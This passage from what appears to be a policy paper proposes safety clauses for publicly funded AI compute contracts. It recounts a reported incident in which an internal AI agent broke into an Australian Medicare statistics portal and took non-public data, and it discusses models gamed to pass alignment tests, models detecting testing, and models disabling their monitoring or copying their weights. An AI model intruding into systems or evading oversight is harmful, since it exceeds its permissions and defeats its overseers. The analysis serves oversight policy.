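Confidentiality rules should protect the model's design and training data but not hide bad results. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* recommends securing publication by contract "before findings exist to be suppressed". The evaluator could send its full report to the developer and the state, then publish a summary on the day of release. The developer could ask for trade secrets to be removed from the summary, and the evaluator would leave out instructions that could help an attacker. The state would settle any disagreement within ten days.

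If the developer chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to be lenient. The state could instead hire the evaluator, using 1% of the value of each large allocation. An allocation of 7 million hours at €2 an hour is worth €14 million, so this would provide €140,000, or 140 days of specialist work at €1,000 a day. The developer would also contribute 1% of its hours to run the tests. If a difficult evaluation cost more, the state would have to pay the difference or accept a narrower test.

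### Incident reporting after the Medicare breach

NIS2's deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification are a sensible basis for a compute contract. The directive also requires a final report one month after the notification. But an incident in Australia in 2026 shows that deadlines alone are not enough.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from government emails and text messages. On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

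OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

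If NIS2's deadlines had applied from 12 August, the early warning would have been due on 13 August and the fuller notification on 15 August. OpenAI's email came four weeks after the first deadline. But 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by 12 August, so a deadline that runs only from when a developer becomes aware of an incident would not have prevented most of the delay. Such a deadline also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The contract should therefore require developers to check the logs of agents with access to outside systems within, say, 14 days of each run.

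NIS2 would probably not have covered the breach as OpenAI's incident anyway, because the portal belonged to somebody else, who did not know about the attack. A compute contract can avoid this problem with a wider definition:

> The developer shall notify the contact point, and the owner of any affected system, within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that its model has entered a system without permission, evaded the developer's controls or contributed to serious harm. This duty applies during training, testing and internal use as well as after release.

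The words about internal use matter because a duty that began at release would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was not a public product. The contract must name an office staffed day and night as the contact point. An operator that discovers an intruder on its site would use the same contact point and send the same reports.

Australia is planning a similar legal duty. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to rapidly notify the government of incidents including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. That phrase would cover the Medicare agent if OpenAI had not wanted it to break in. Read literally, it would also cover a chatbot's rude answer, so a contract needs to limit the duty to incidents with actual or likely harm.

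### Alignment testing: a pass mark or disclosure

The simplest alignment clause would set a pass mark, such as acceptable behaviour in 95% of a fixed set of test cases. Bidders and developers would know exactly what they had to achieve, and the buyer could easily check whether they had. But a developer can train a model to pass the test without making it behave better elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the models could misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. They also trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task from facing one itself, and this cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

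A pass mark doesn't show which of these two ways a developer used to improve its score, and the direct one is the obvious choice for a company with a tight deadline. Secret questions would help, as they would in South Korea's contest. But a developer that knows the general style of a test can write thousands of similar cases, and a model may also detect that it is being tested.

The draft therefore requires the developer to report every alignment test it ran on the final model and on earlier versions, including tests that went badly. The developer would also describe its methods and state whether the training data contained cases similar to the tests. For the largest projects, the outside evaluator would add tests that the developer had not seen. If the developer's own results were much better than the evaluator's, the gap would suggest that the developer had trained the model for its own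 tests.

A breach of this duty is fairly easy to prove, because the results are either missing or false. The remedy also does not depend on whether a particular score measures alignment correctly, which researchers still dispute. But a developer could comply with it by honestly reporting terrible results and still release the model.

The contract can reduce that risk without a general pass mark. It could list a few serious behaviours, such as a model disabling its own monitoring or trying to copy its weights elsewhere. If the evaluator observed such behaviour twice in tests the developer had not seen, the developer would have to postpone the release until it had found a cause and the evaluator had repeated the tests. This would still be a kind of pass mark, but only for the listed behaviours, and training on a known set of questions would help the developer much less in meeting it.

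### Objections about the law and bargaining power

A developer in Europe could reasonably object that the AI Act already requires testing and incident reports for models with systemic risk. For those models, a contract should let the developer submit the same documents and evaluations, so it would add little beyond quicker remedies and deeper access. The Act doesn't require testing or incident reports for models below its systemic-risk threshold. South Korea's main safety duties start at ten times the EU's threshold, Britain has no general AI statute, and the US government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. A contract may therefore impose the only binding safety duties that a state-funded developer has.

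Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the planned Australian regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. If other countries passed similar laws, most of the model clauses would become redundant, though the clause on site security would still be useful.

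The objection that developers will go to private clouds is correct for the largest companies, which don't need public hours. It is less convincing for a company that receives 7 million free hours, because saving €14 million should outweigh the cost of some tests unless the 45-day wait would lose it an important customer. But a gigafactory's private customers pay the market price and can get the same chips elsewhere. The draft therefore applies evaluation access and alignment testing only to developers that receive public hours, while the security requirement covers the whole site.

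The drawback of this division is that a private customer could train a more dangerous model on the next rack without any outside test. To prevent that, the state would probably need a law that also covers private data centres, because a contract that drove customers to a competitor would not make their models any safer.

An operator may also argue that a minority buyer cannot dictate terms for a whole site. The EU's contribution to a gigafactory is capped at 17% of the equipment spending, and even with the states' share, public buyers would use only a small part of the site's computing hours. But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the public money as "guaranteed demand". Five years of certain income can help a consortium borrow, so the public contract may be worth more to it than the share of hours suggests. The Future Society also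 warns that demand from large private customers may fall short of what the EU expects, which would make the public buyer even more important.

Governments also control permits and often influence access to electricity. If a zone cuts the wait from four years to four months, as Shamir and Negele propose, an operator could start earning money more than three years sooner. Few operators would give that up to avoid a security test. This leverage works best for conditions on the site. A government would find it harder to justify withdrawing a building permit because a tenant's customer had released an untested model.

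### Objections about cost, capacity and enforcement

Fixed costs burden small firms most. An evaluation costing €100,000 would take up less than 1% of the value of a 7-million-hour allocation but the entire value of a 50,000-hour one. If every project had to pay for an evaluation, many start-ups would stop applying, while large companies would be barely affected. Under the draft, firms allocated fewer than 700,000 hours only have to report incidents, unless their purpose is sensitive. The state pays for the evaluator's staff in every case. Shamir and Negele similarly exempt smaller data centres because the measures would be too costly or unnecessary for them. CFG wants its higher security tiers to apply only to critical uses on a regularly updated list.

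A small biotechnology company could still face a test that costs more than its computing time. The state should pay for that test too. If the state can't afford the test, it should probably not fund the project, since the company is even less likely to pay for one itself.

Evaluators are also scarce. After Australia announced that its AI Safety Institute would test models, the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The number of evaluations depends heavily on the trigger. If the member states match the EU's first payments to all seven gigafactories and an hour costs €2, the public buyers would get about a billion hours over five years. Of these, 560 million would be for the two service layers on which developers train models, enough for at most 80 projects of 7 million hours each, or about 16 a year.

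One well-staffed institute might manage 16 evaluations a year. A trigger of 700,000 hours could require up to about 160, so the draft asks projects of that size only for disclosure. As a further remedy, Bas and Acelas propose a compute budget for the AI Office, which would pass most of it on to academics and outside evaluators. More groups could then learn to test large models, although it would take some years to produce experienced staff. CEPS (2025), another Brussels think tank, suggests steering the gigafactories towards breakthroughs in safety and reliability, which could eventually improve the tests.

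A more serious problem is that the operator can see little of its customers' work. Its usage records are usually enough to tell one large training run from thousands of small jobs, but not to tell whether a customer is training a model to write poetry or malware. Inspecting the data would reveal more, but it would also expose trade secrets, and many customers would object. Under the draft, the developer therefore declares what it is training, and the operator checks only that the hours and the pattern of use fit the declaration.

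Better hardware could make these declarations more reliable. The Future Society wants the high-security gigafactory it proposes to have chips that produce cryptographic evidence of which software ran, whether the data was encrypted, and whether anyone altered the model. An operator could then confirm, without reading the weights, that the model a developer submitted for testing was the one the developer had trained. The evidence would not show whether the model was dangerous. A cloud company that rents out part of the site would also have to pass on the evidence from its own customers.

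If a developer has already published its weights, none of the remedies can undo the release. The state can test models before release and reconsider rules that push developers towards publication, such as EuroHPC's open-weights condition for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and the American pilot's rule on open research products.

Heim and Anderljung suggested that the NAIRR host models itself and let researchers use them through an online interface. The operator could then watch for misuse and cut off a user, while most researchers would still have access. But researchers would depend on the host, and some studies need more control over the weights than an interface allows. A contract could require 60 days of hosted access before the developer publishes the weights. If users found a serious problem in that time, the developer could still fix it or keep the weights private.
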